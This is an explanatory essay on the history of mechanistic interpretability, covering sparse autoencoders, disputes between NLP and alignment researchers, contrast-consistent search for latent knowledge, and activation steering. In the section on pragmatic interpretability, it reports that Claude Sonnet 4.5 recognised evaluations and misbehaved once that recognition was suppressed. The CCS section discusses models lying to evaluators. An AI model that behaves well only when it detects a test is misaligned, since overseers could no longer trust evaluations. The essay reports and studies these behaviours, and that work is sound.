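The mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works for a surname that has appeared only once, a page earlier. Researchers can test the explanation by switching off one of the heads and checking whether the model stops completing patterns. But Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that a complete account would also have to explain how the model detects that "ABABA" repeats, and how it gets from attending to the earlier Bs to predicting another.

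### How a sparse autoencoder separates mixed features

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. This makes it hard to understand a network by breaking it into neurons, even though they are its most obvious parts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a pattern of activity across many neurons) and letting the directions overlap.

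A layer with only two neurons might represent three concepts, with cats producing the activations (1, 0), cars (0, 1) and court cases (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to both cats and court cases. If we observe (0.7, 0.7), we can't tell whether the text is about a court case or mentions a cat and a car.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle the first one's activations. It has two halves. The encoder takes the list of activations, x, and computes a much longer list of feature strengths, f, setting any negative values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction for each feature, weighted by that feature's strength. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

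(squared difference between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features at once. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the example. It can rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from court cases at strength 1, which adds λ to the penalty, or from cats and cars at strength 0.7 each, which adds 1.4λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

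The method gives the right answer only if each text involves few of the concepts the network represents. If cats and cars often appeared together, the method could detect court cases that weren't there. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that sparse autoencoders assume concepts combine by simple addition, and that researchers still need expensive experiments to show the model uses the features they find.

### A name invented for computer vision

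Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a 2020–2021 series of articles by him and other OpenAI researchers about networks that classify images. Researchers mostly explained such networks with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the output, but many had come to distrust them. Olah has recalled that shortly before he left Google Brain, these maps led a senior colleague to tell him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade such people to consider a different method.

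Olah drew a boundary of the kind Gieryn studied, but between two methods in computer vision. He wrote these recollections in 2024, but the first Circuits article supports them, because it used "mechanistic" to describe how a network's weights implement its neurons. He hoped to win over machine learning colleagues, and in this account he doesn't set the alignment community against academia.

Several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from images to language. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing language models since at least 2016. They trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a model's activations contain some piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word. They also studied attention heads and traced behaviours to single neurons. In 2018 they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, which immediately became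 one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and by 2020 interpretability had its own track at ACL's main conference. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its goals and methods in language continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

The newcomers were ignorant of the ACL literature partly because machine learning researchers in general treated vision as central and language as an application. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. Someone arriving from computer vision in 2021 could easily have missed the ACL literature, whether or not they belonged to an alignment forum.

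### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four definitions of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrow technical definition covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. The broad technical definition covers any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural definition covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and the broad cultural definition covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

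Some papers fit one definition of mechanistic interpretability but not another. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues, including Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, used causal interventions on a language model's internal components to study gender bias. Their work meets the strictest technical definition, but someone using the term culturally would exclude it.

| Definition | Induction heads, 2022 | Vig's gender bias study, 2020 | A typical NLP probing study |
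|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Yes | Yes | No, because it finds only correlations |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Yes | No | No |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For their history of the two groups, Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by the authors' networks and background. A paper belongs to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment community associated with it, and to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. This is a version of the training rule. It suits a social history, but sorting people by whom they know builds some of the separation into the categories, so we can't then treat it as a discovery that the groups know different people.

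They report that Neel Nanda, one of the best-known mechanistic researchers, had trouble drawing the line too. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda declined to give a strict technical definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper on ROME, a method for editing the facts that a model has stored. But he classified the ROME paper itself as not mechanistic. (The credit was also wrong, since Vig's group and another had used the technique on neural networks in 2020.)

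Nanda's sorting can be defended as a distinction of purpose. Patching helps to explain a model, whereas ROME changes one, so a person could reasonably call patching interpretability and its application in ROME something else. But that distinction can't separate the alignment community from academics who used patching to explain models.

### Separate venues and public complaints

The division was real for a few years by the first two of the four tests, self-description and publication. Nanda's guide shows that one side thought of itself as distinct in 2022. In early 2023, people inside the safety group were dividing the field into "mechanistic" and, somewhat pejoratively, "traditional" interpretability. On the other side, the NLP researcher Michael Saxon complained that year about a group of people studying language models who didn't engage with ACL's literature.

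The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing at all, in case the findings helped people build more powerful AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that each side misread the other as a result. Mechanistic researchers may have assumed that academics stayed off the forums because they weren't interested, when many academics didn't know the forums existed.

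Missing citations annoyed the academics most. Belinkov complained in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations had ignored about five years of work. Shauli Ravfogel wrote of another piece that many of its claims had already been published and that such omissions were "not atypical". Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". These posts were written at the time, but Saphra and Wiegreffe selected them, and nobody in the exchange had counted citations. Saphra and Wiegreffe both belong to the NLP side by their own sorting rule. They published their history at BlackboxNLP in November 2024, in proceedings that Belinkov co-edited, though they also thanked Olah and Nanda for discussing it with them.

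The third test, whether the two groups rarely collaborated, gives a less clear result. In 2023 Nanda published a paper with Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, at a leading machine learning conference. Steinhardt also co-wrote a well-known circuits paper with researchers at Redwood Research. Later that year Nanda co-wrote a paper with Atticus Geiger, whose group had been among the first to use activation patching. Andreas joked about reinvented probes, but he also co-wrote a paper that Saphra and Wiegreffe list among the mechanistic community's work. These few joint papers show that the safety group had university collaborators at the height of the complaints, though it had largely missed the specialists at ACL.

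The timing of the complaints fits this. Mechanistic researchers had begun submitting to academic conferences by 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say the new contact made the differences in norms more obvious. Academics could hardly complain about papers they had never seen, so there were probably fewer complaints in 2021 and 2022, when the isolation was most complete, and the quarrel probably came as it was ending.

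### Casper and the charge of renaming

The most detailed criticism of the safety group came from Stephen Casper, who had ties to both sides. He had worked with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, as an intern at UC Berkeley, and by 2023 he was a doctoral student at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell. That year he published the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, one of which accused the AI safety interpretability community of reinventing, reframing or renaming existing research. He thanked Olah and Nanda, among others, for discussions and comments. When he discussed the series with Filan in May 2023, he spoke of what "we" worry about as alignment researchers. By Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule, he would probably count as a member of the group he criticised.

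Casper's main example was superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had written in 2012 about the "entanglement" of representations across neurons, and a large literature on "disentanglement" followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" for words with several meanings and the vectors that represent them. Olah's team wrote about neurons that respond to unrelated features in 2017, and in 2020 called them polysemantic. Casper argued that the mainstream and the safety community were now working on the same problem under different names, and that the newer names kept the two groups apart. He also pointed to a 2022 Anthropic paper that reduced polysemanticity by making neurons in a layer compete to be active. Researchers had long known that such competition helps, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, already used a form of it.

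Casper had heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. In a survey of interpretability he had co-written, only one of the 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew a significant part of their content from the safety group, though these proportions depend on how the survey divided the field. He made related complaints about several other lines of work, including the name of a method for detecting when a model outputs something it represents as false.

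Forum replies were divided. One commenter strongly agreed, saw similar habits in research on learning human values, and added that the community had neglected years of work by Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts on testing causal explanations of networks. Another thought some of Casper's comparisons were far too strong, such as the one between the search for circuits and program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. This commenter thought two problems could be similar without one being a reinvention of the other. A third strongly downvoted the post, arguing that reframing and reinventing are valuable in themselves and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for them. Casper replied that he didn't know of a strong version and asked to hear one.

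A few months later, Casper himself gave Filan an example of how reinvention can help. Turing machines and the lambda calculus both define what a computer can calculate, and he said mathematicians arguably learned more from having both. The example supports reinvention less than it seems to, because Alan Turing added an appendix to his 1936 paper sketching a proof that the two were equivalent. Two vocabularies are useful when someone translates between them, and Casper had complained that too few people were doing so.

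Filan pointed out that one of the original papers did discuss disentanglement, and that the Anthropic paper named competition between neurons as one of several possible remedies. Casper agreed that there were citations and said he wasn't accusing the researchers of ignorance. He was concerned that their readers, himself included, heard about the Anthropic method and little else because of what circulated in their social circle. This is a weaker charge than the one in his post, and a more plausible one, since it requires only that busy people read what their friends are reading.

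In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that the field took almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks. Neuroscientists were studying "mixed selectivity", in which one neuron responds to several things, perhaps as early as 1998. The idea that a neural system could represent more features than it has neurons may go back to a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. If Sharkey is right, "entanglement" was also a new name for something older. Under the ancestry rule, the sparse autoencoder belongs to neuroscience at least as much as to either side of the dispute, although Anthropic's 2023 version made it popular.

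Replying to a comment, Sharkey guessed that knowing the neuroscience would have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount. He co-wrote one of the early papers on sparse autoencoders for language models, so he isn't a neutral judge. Nobody seems to have a better estimate of how much the isolation slowed the field, and Casper didn't try to measure it.

### Whether the division changed the work

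The fourth test is whether the groups did different work because they were separate. Complaints about reinvention are evidence that they didn't, because reinventing a method means doing much the same work as its first inventors. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the mechanistic community brought a distinct culture to language models, not a different methodology. They find differences only in emphasis, with NLP researchers drawing more on linguistics and formal language theory and mechanistic researchers concentrating on circuits. The discovery of induction heads was an advance, since earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, but it extended an existing line of research.

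Membership in the community did influence which problems researchers chose. Academics had worked on sparse representations of language since at least 2018 without starting a rush. After Anthropic published promising results in 2023, a flurry of papers on sparse autoencoders followed, and Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. The team later concluded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the method did not seem useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into it. Better models and larger budgets explain some of the rush, but it is hard to explain the rest without a community whose members watched what Anthropic did.

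Mechanistic interpretability thus passes the first two tests for roughly 2021 to 2023, and the other two only in part. The divide it reveals also doesn't match a simple split between academia and the alignment community. The alignment researchers had professors as co-authors and the backing of a lab with large computers, and the academics they overlooked belonged mainly to one specialty, the natural language processing field centered on ACL.

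### Academics adopt the name

Many NLP researchers began to use the mechanistic community's name once it had money and students. Charities tied to effective altruism had given millions in grants for such work, and MATS had become a main entry point for people from outside machine learning. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked researchers who had not yet started a doctorate which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability.

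The founders of mechanistic interpretability seem to have welcomed newcomers, unlike the founders of nanotechnology, who united to exclude them. Nanda wrote in 2024 that he was happy to see people with no connection to effective altruism using the term.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how mixed the field had become by January 2025. Sharkey and colleagues published it in September 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Its 29 authors, Casper among them, include six from the nonprofit Apollo Research, several from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, one each from FAR.AI, METR and MATS, and academics from Harvard, MIT, King's College London and Imperial College. The employer rule can only divide the paper among institutions, and even that division is provisional, because a footnote records work done before a move to Anthropic.

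The workshops grew in the same direction. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major academic conference was at ICML in 2024. The second, at NeurIPS in 2025, advertised an "expanded scope" and attracted more than 600 people. For the third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno defined the subject in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* as the study of how neural networks function, which covers nearly everything BlackboxNLP has published since 2018. They also planned the programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, a disagreement that doesn't follow the old division between alignment researchers and academics.

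### What the term covers now

Google DeepMind's team had helped to start that debate at the end of November 2025, when it announced that it was giving up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda (2025) presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now picks a concrete task related to the safety of future systems, tries the simplest methods first, and counts success on the task as evidence of progress.

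Its leading example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but only because it was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the pattern of activations associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which many had hoped would find cleaner patterns for this kind of job, did no better than the simple subtraction. The DeepMind team had also predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still rates the method highly for finding things in a model that nobody knew to look for, but doesn't consider it reverse-engineering, because the reconstruction loses too much of the original activation.

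The team concluded that its new programme was not really mechanistic interpretability, but called the question unimportant. An appendix sorts research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding. The team now works on anything that does either, including reading a model's written reasoning and steering its activations to control the model. Under this scheme, ROME, which Nanda had left out in 2022, would be grouped with the Sonnet example as work that uses internals to change behaviour.

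Casper had argued in 2023 that the safety community did too much basic science and too little engineering, and the team credited him among those who had made its points earlier. It also thanked Potts, one of the academics whose work the community was neglecting, according to the forum commenter. Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours by saying that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but that its most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

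People on the alignment forums now tend to call the original programme "ambitious mech interp" and use the unqualified name for any method that examines a model's internals to understand or predict what it does. A university probing study from 2017 fits that description, although its authors would not have used the name and the alignment community would not have claimed the work. The alignment community can therefore be credited with the name and the circuits programme, but NLP researchers were already doing mechanistic interpretability in the current sense of the term.

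## Contrast-consistent search: a university paper counted as alignment-community work

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of reading from a language model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Collin Burns, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt were at Berkeley, and Haotian Ye was at Peking University. Casper still used this university paper as an example when he accused the AI safety interpretability community of renaming existing research.

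### Looking for something that behaves like truth

An ordinary probe learns from examples that people have already marked as true or false. CCS does without those marks, and relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question. It works like this:

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two versions form a contrast pair.
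2. Run both versions through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Without this step, the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a probe to turn each version's activations into a probability that the version is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.

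Training adjusts the probe to minimise this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to one, and the second penalises hedging.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

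A probe trained with only the first term could get a perfect score by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, and one trained with only the second could do so by calling every statement false. CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so the pair (0.9, 0.2) gives a probability of 0.85 that the answer is "Yes".

A probe that gets every answer backwards, outputting (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), also has zero loss, so the loss doesn't determine which output means "true". Burns and his co-authors therefore scored both readings against the correct test answers and kept the better one. So CCS did use some labels, and its accuracy could never fall below 50%. In an appendix, they sketched a way to choose the reading without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group where the probe puts that claim is the false one.

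### A gain of four percentage points

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

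The loss function accounts for little of this gain. The authors also tried two simpler methods, which take the difference between the activations in each pair and sort these differences into two groups. These methods averaged 70.1% and 70.2%, so most of the gain seems to come from the contrast pairs.

The researchers also tested whether CCS could find the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers noted that a series of correct answers had a similar effect. UnifiedQA's accuracy may therefore have fallen only because the input was unusual, so the result doesn't establish that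 the model encoded right answers it didn't output.

They had somewhat better evidence from DeBERTa, a model designed to fill in blanks. They gave it product reviews with no blanks to fill, so its output meant little. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, against 71.6% for a method that used the output. This result comes from one model and one dataset, but it suggests that CCS wasn't just reproducing the model's output.

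### The same work for two audiences

Within two weeks of the preprint, Burns published a companion post on the Alignment Forum, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). He addressed it explicitly to alignment researchers.

The paper begins with a problem familiar to machine learning researchers. A model that learns to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and a model that learns to please human raters may make errors that the raters don't notice. The authors wait until the end to raise the possibility that models could develop reasons to lie to the people evaluating them. In the post, Burns starts from future systems that know more than any human. He imagines a model that has learned to predict news articles from their dates well enough to predict future articles. Such a model would know a great deal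 about the world, but nobody has a way to find out what it believes, and human feedback won't help if humans can't check the claims.

This is close to a problem that the Alignment Research Center calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In a report that the paper cites, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't evaluate the answer, and they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. The paper discusses ELK in a few sentences on related work. In the post, Burns mentions ELK when he states the problem, and he says in a footnote that he is more or less happy with its definition of honesty. In both places he distinguishes ELK, a worst-case theoretical problem, from his own aim of making progress by experimenting on existing models.

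Burns therefore gave both audiences compatible reasons for the work, with different emphasis. He and his co-authors were also open about its connection to alignment when they presented the paper in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where its keywords include "AI alignment" and "AI safety".

The two versions differ more in their caveats. The paper states two limitations: CCS needs a direction in the activations that separates true from false, and it hadn't been tested on models that lie. In the post, Burns lists six things the paper does not show, including that anyone can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He guesses that current models may represent only "what a human would say is true", which is a serious qualification to a paper about discovering a model's knowledge. This warning appears only in the forum post, although the paper was the version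 that went through peer review. A reviewer who commented on Burns's post in January 2024 found it "substantially more nuanced" than the paper.

The post also gives some evidence of how Burns saw the two communities in 2022. He complains that the alignment community underrates a lesson from deep learning, that networks often represent meaningful features in simple ways. He also worries that much theoretical alignment work is ungrounded or intractable and that much of the empirical work avoids the central difficulty. He evidently thought of the alignment community as a distinct group, and wrote as a member who had learned some of his ideas elsewhere.

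### Casper's label and the missing citations

In 2023, Casper described CCS as coming from the AI safety interpretability community. He thought the approach promising and called his objections nitpicks. He would have named the method "contrastive probing", and he preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised" because the method needs paired true and false statements. He also wrote that the authors used a probe without engaging with the probing literature, although researchers had already trained probes without supervision.

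The bibliography supports his claim about the citations. It has nearly sixty entries but none of the standard papers on probing. It omits Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's 2016 paper on linear probes, which later papers on CCS cite. The closest entry is a 2016 study of gender bias in word representations, cited in an appendix as similar in spirit to one of the paper's simpler methods.

The byline is harder to reconcile with Casper's label. The paper is entirely academic under the employer rule. It is also academic under the venue rule, because it appeared as a preprint and then at a conference, with the forum post as a companion. If Casper is right that CCS is a form of probing, the method is academic under the ancestry rule too. The training rule doesn't support his label much either, because the research came out of two universities.

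The paper's funding partly supports counting it as alignment-community work. Burns held an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, but the acknowledgements mention no such support for the other three authors. The authors also thank Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and providing resources.

The motive rule supports Casper best, because both the paper and the post present the work as a response to misaligned AI. He may have meant something looser, since he described the community as held together by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum. Burns fits that description because he posted on the forum and discussed the work with Christiano and with Beth Barnes, who later led METR. Klein fits it less well. The bibliography includes two of his earlier papers on prompting language models, one from EMNLP, a major NLP conference.

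The missing citations are also harder to explain because Klein, who co-wrote the paper, published in NLP, unlike the newcomers from computer vision. Casper used the omission as evidence that the safety community neglects outside research. Under the employer rule, the omission is evidence that researchers at Berkeley neglected it too.

### Other features that pass the test

The alignment community treated the paper as its own. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a LessWrong post, welcomed it as a new approach to ELK, and the post's author thought solving ELK would "dwarf all other AI safety accomplishments". According to the reviewer of Burns's post, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about the paper, and Yudkowsky called it "Very Dignified Work!"

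CCS assumes that few features besides truth give opposite values to a statement and its negation. The most damaging criticism came a year later from Google DeepMind, when Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. For example, a probe that outputs (1, 0) for every question that contains a number and (0, 1) for every question that doesn't has zero loss on each pair, but carries no information about the answers.

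Farquhar's team also ran experiments, because the proof doesn't show that a real network has a convenient direction for any such feature. They found settings in which CCS and similar methods picked up some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

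Burns had anticipated part of this in the post, where he predicted that a future model would represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Barnes had suggested that one way to choose was to use questions too hard for any human, on which the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50% and the feature for the model's belief should give a more confident one. The plan depends on the list being short, and the DeepMind result is a reason to doubt that it would be, because many features unrelated to truth could pass a consistency test alone.

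The DeepMind paper is also relevant to the citation test for a real division. It cites Alain and Bengio's probing paper and a study of concepts in the language model BERT alongside the ELK report, Burns's forum post and several other posts about CCS. Within about a year, researchers from both communities had responded to the CCS paper, which supposedly showed that one of them was isolated. Casper himself wrote one of the follow-up papers with Hadfield-Menell and Andreas, the MIT professor who had joked about reinventing probing.

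Researchers then analysed the method and reused parts of it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traced the problem to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the "Yes" or "No" at the end. The next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still recover the right answer. The best one used contrast pairs, as Burns's team had, but trained on them with logistic regression, which needs the labelled answers that CCS was supposed to make unnecessary.

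The forum reviewer concluded that CCS in its original form was not especially promising for eliciting knowledge and that the paper somewhat overstated its results. The reviewer also gave Burns a lot of credit for running the experiment when many people, including the reviewer, had expected it to fail.

### The authors after 2022

Burns went on to work on the same general problem at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and eleven colleagues, including Burns, published *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which presents a new method for drawing out a model's abilities without human labels. The method trains the language model itself instead of adding a probe. For identifying common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging helpfulness, they report results competitive with training on human labels. They also trained a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5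 that did better than a similar assistant trained with human supervision. These are the developers' own results, and good performance without labels doesn't necessarily show what a model believes about questions that nobody can answer.

Two of the thirteen authors list a university, and most of the others, including Jan Leike, list Anthropic. Under the employer rule, Burns's 2022 paper therefore counts as wholly academic and this one as mostly lab work, although their aims are much the same. His methods changed, but so did his access to models, since the 2022 experiments used models anyone could download. Like Christiano, Burns seems to have kept working on the same problem after he moved.

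Steinhardt worked with both communities from a single university post, which a label based on his employer would not show. Besides his papers with Redwood Research and Nanda, he wrote a 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems with Hendrycks and others.

In 2026 the US government considered Burns for director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Christiano had been head of safety. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* relayed a report that the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was still being onboarded, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says he left less than a week after taking office. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he lost the job because the White House realised he used to work for Anthropic.

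## Activation steering: several groups reach similar methods in 2022 and 2023

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations while it runs. CCS used pairs of contrasting texts to extract information from a model, and steering uses similar pairs to push the model's output towards one side of the contrast. Four groups published versions of this idea between May 2022 and October 2023. One group was spread across seven universities and two nonprofits, and the other three worked mainly at a nonprofit institute for general AI research, at Harvard, and in the MATS fellowship programme. People still disagree about who deserves the credit, partly because one group published on a forum first and partly because the methods are similar but not identical.

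### Adding a difference to the activations

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer. Call them h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Subtract one from the other and multiply the result by a number c, which sets the strength.
4. Run the model on a new prompt, add the result to its activations at the same layer, and let the run continue.

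If h stands for the new prompt's own activations, the model carries on with

h + c × (h⁺ − h⁻)

Suppose a layer has only two activations. "Love" produces (3, 1) and "Hate" produces (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). Multiplying it by c = 3 gives the steering vector (6, −3). Adding this vector to a new prompt's activations changes them from (1, 5) to (7, 2), and the later layers take the new values as input.

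Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removes whatever the two prompts have in common, such as being single English words at the start of a text. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can apply it can also stop. But it requires access to the activations, which the public doesn't have for models that frontier labs keep on their own servers.

### Four ways to find the direction

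In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for vectors that would each make the smallest version of GPT-2, which has twelve layers, produce a sentence they chose. For each sentence, they added a random vector to the model's activations and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as likely as possible. When they added the vector at the sixth or seventh layer, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. On a scale where 100 means an exact match, adding it to the input layer scored 34, and adding it just before the output scored 7.

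A vector that makes a model repeat one sentence isn't much use for controlling its behaviour. In a second experiment, the same researchers found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews, averaged each set, and took the difference. They then added multiples of this difference to the vectors of new sentences. At a strength of 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." At 1.5, the same sentence became a loop about bitter taste. The method changed sentiment about as well as some models built for the purpose, though methods from machine translation did much better. The formula is the same as the one above, except that it uses vectors found by optimisation instead of activations recorded from prompts.

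In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and three colleagues, all at Harvard, tried to make models more truthful. Using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract popular misconceptions, they trained a separate probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then took the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations in the truthful direction for every word the model produced.

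They compared several directions on the model LLaMA-7B, using a score that rewards answers for being both true and informative:

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Found by CCS | 33.4% |
| Found by training a probe | 34.8% |
| Average for true answers minus average for false answers | 42.3% |

The plain difference of averages performed best by a wide margin. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On LLaMA itself, steering scored lower than ordinary prompting. In a separate comparison using 5% of the questions as training data, steering reached 43.5%, putting worked examples in the prompt reached 49.5%, and doing both reached 51.4%. Steering too hard also made the model more likely to answer "I have no comment", which is truthful but unhelpful.

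Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used no labelled answers, probes or optimisation in *Activation Addition*. Their method follows the four steps above and can work with a single pair of prompts. In their best-known example, GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. When they added the difference between the model's activations for "Love" and "Hate", it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

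They also measured how often a steering vector made the model talk about weddings. Without steering, about 2% of completions contained a wedding-related word. With the vector added at the sixth of 48 layers, more than 90% did, and a test on factual questions showed almost no loss of general knowledge. The wedding result comes from one prompt and one random seed, so it shows that the technique can work but gives little evidence of how reliably it does. Turner had earlier used the same subtraction to change the goal of a small agent trained to navigate a maze.

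In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues covered a much wider range of concepts, including honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text. To find the direction for a concept, they used a template to ask the model how much of the concept each of a set of short texts contained, and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. They then took the differences between pairs of activations and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 texts were usually enough.

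The group then compared three ways of using such directions for control. The first, a fixed vector, pushes every input the same way, which they thought might limit its effect. The second, a contrast vector, worked considerably better. It is the difference between the model's activations under two opposing prompts, and it has to be computed again for each new input. The third method trains a small add-on to the model to imitate the contrast vector's effect, so the extra computation happens only once, during training.

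*Representation Engineering* gives figures for reading a model's activations that are easy to confuse with its figures for steering the model. On TruthfulQA, three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3% in the usual test. Choosing answers by reading the models' internal representation of truthfulness raised this to roughly 57–61%. This large gain doesn't mean that the models wrote more truthful answers. *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, a forum post, lists the paper's main contributions as a clear framework, a method that combines reading and control so that each can check the other, and broader evidence that labels are sometimes unnecessary. The post adds that CCS had already shown this last point in fewer cases.

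### Who counts as an academic here

| Paper | First public version | Authors who listed a university |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | May 2022, preprint | 0 of 3 |
| Li and colleagues | June 2023, preprint | 5 of 5 |
| Turner and colleagues | May 2023, forum post; August 2023, preprint | 1 of 6 |
| Zou and colleagues | October 2023, preprint | 13 of 21 |

The paper that academics usually cite as the precedent lists no university affiliations. Subramani and Peters were at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that publishes at the same conferences as universities, and Suresh was at a company, Arrive Bio. In Turner's group, three people listed MATS, two called themselves independent, and one listed both the University of Bristol and a research firm.

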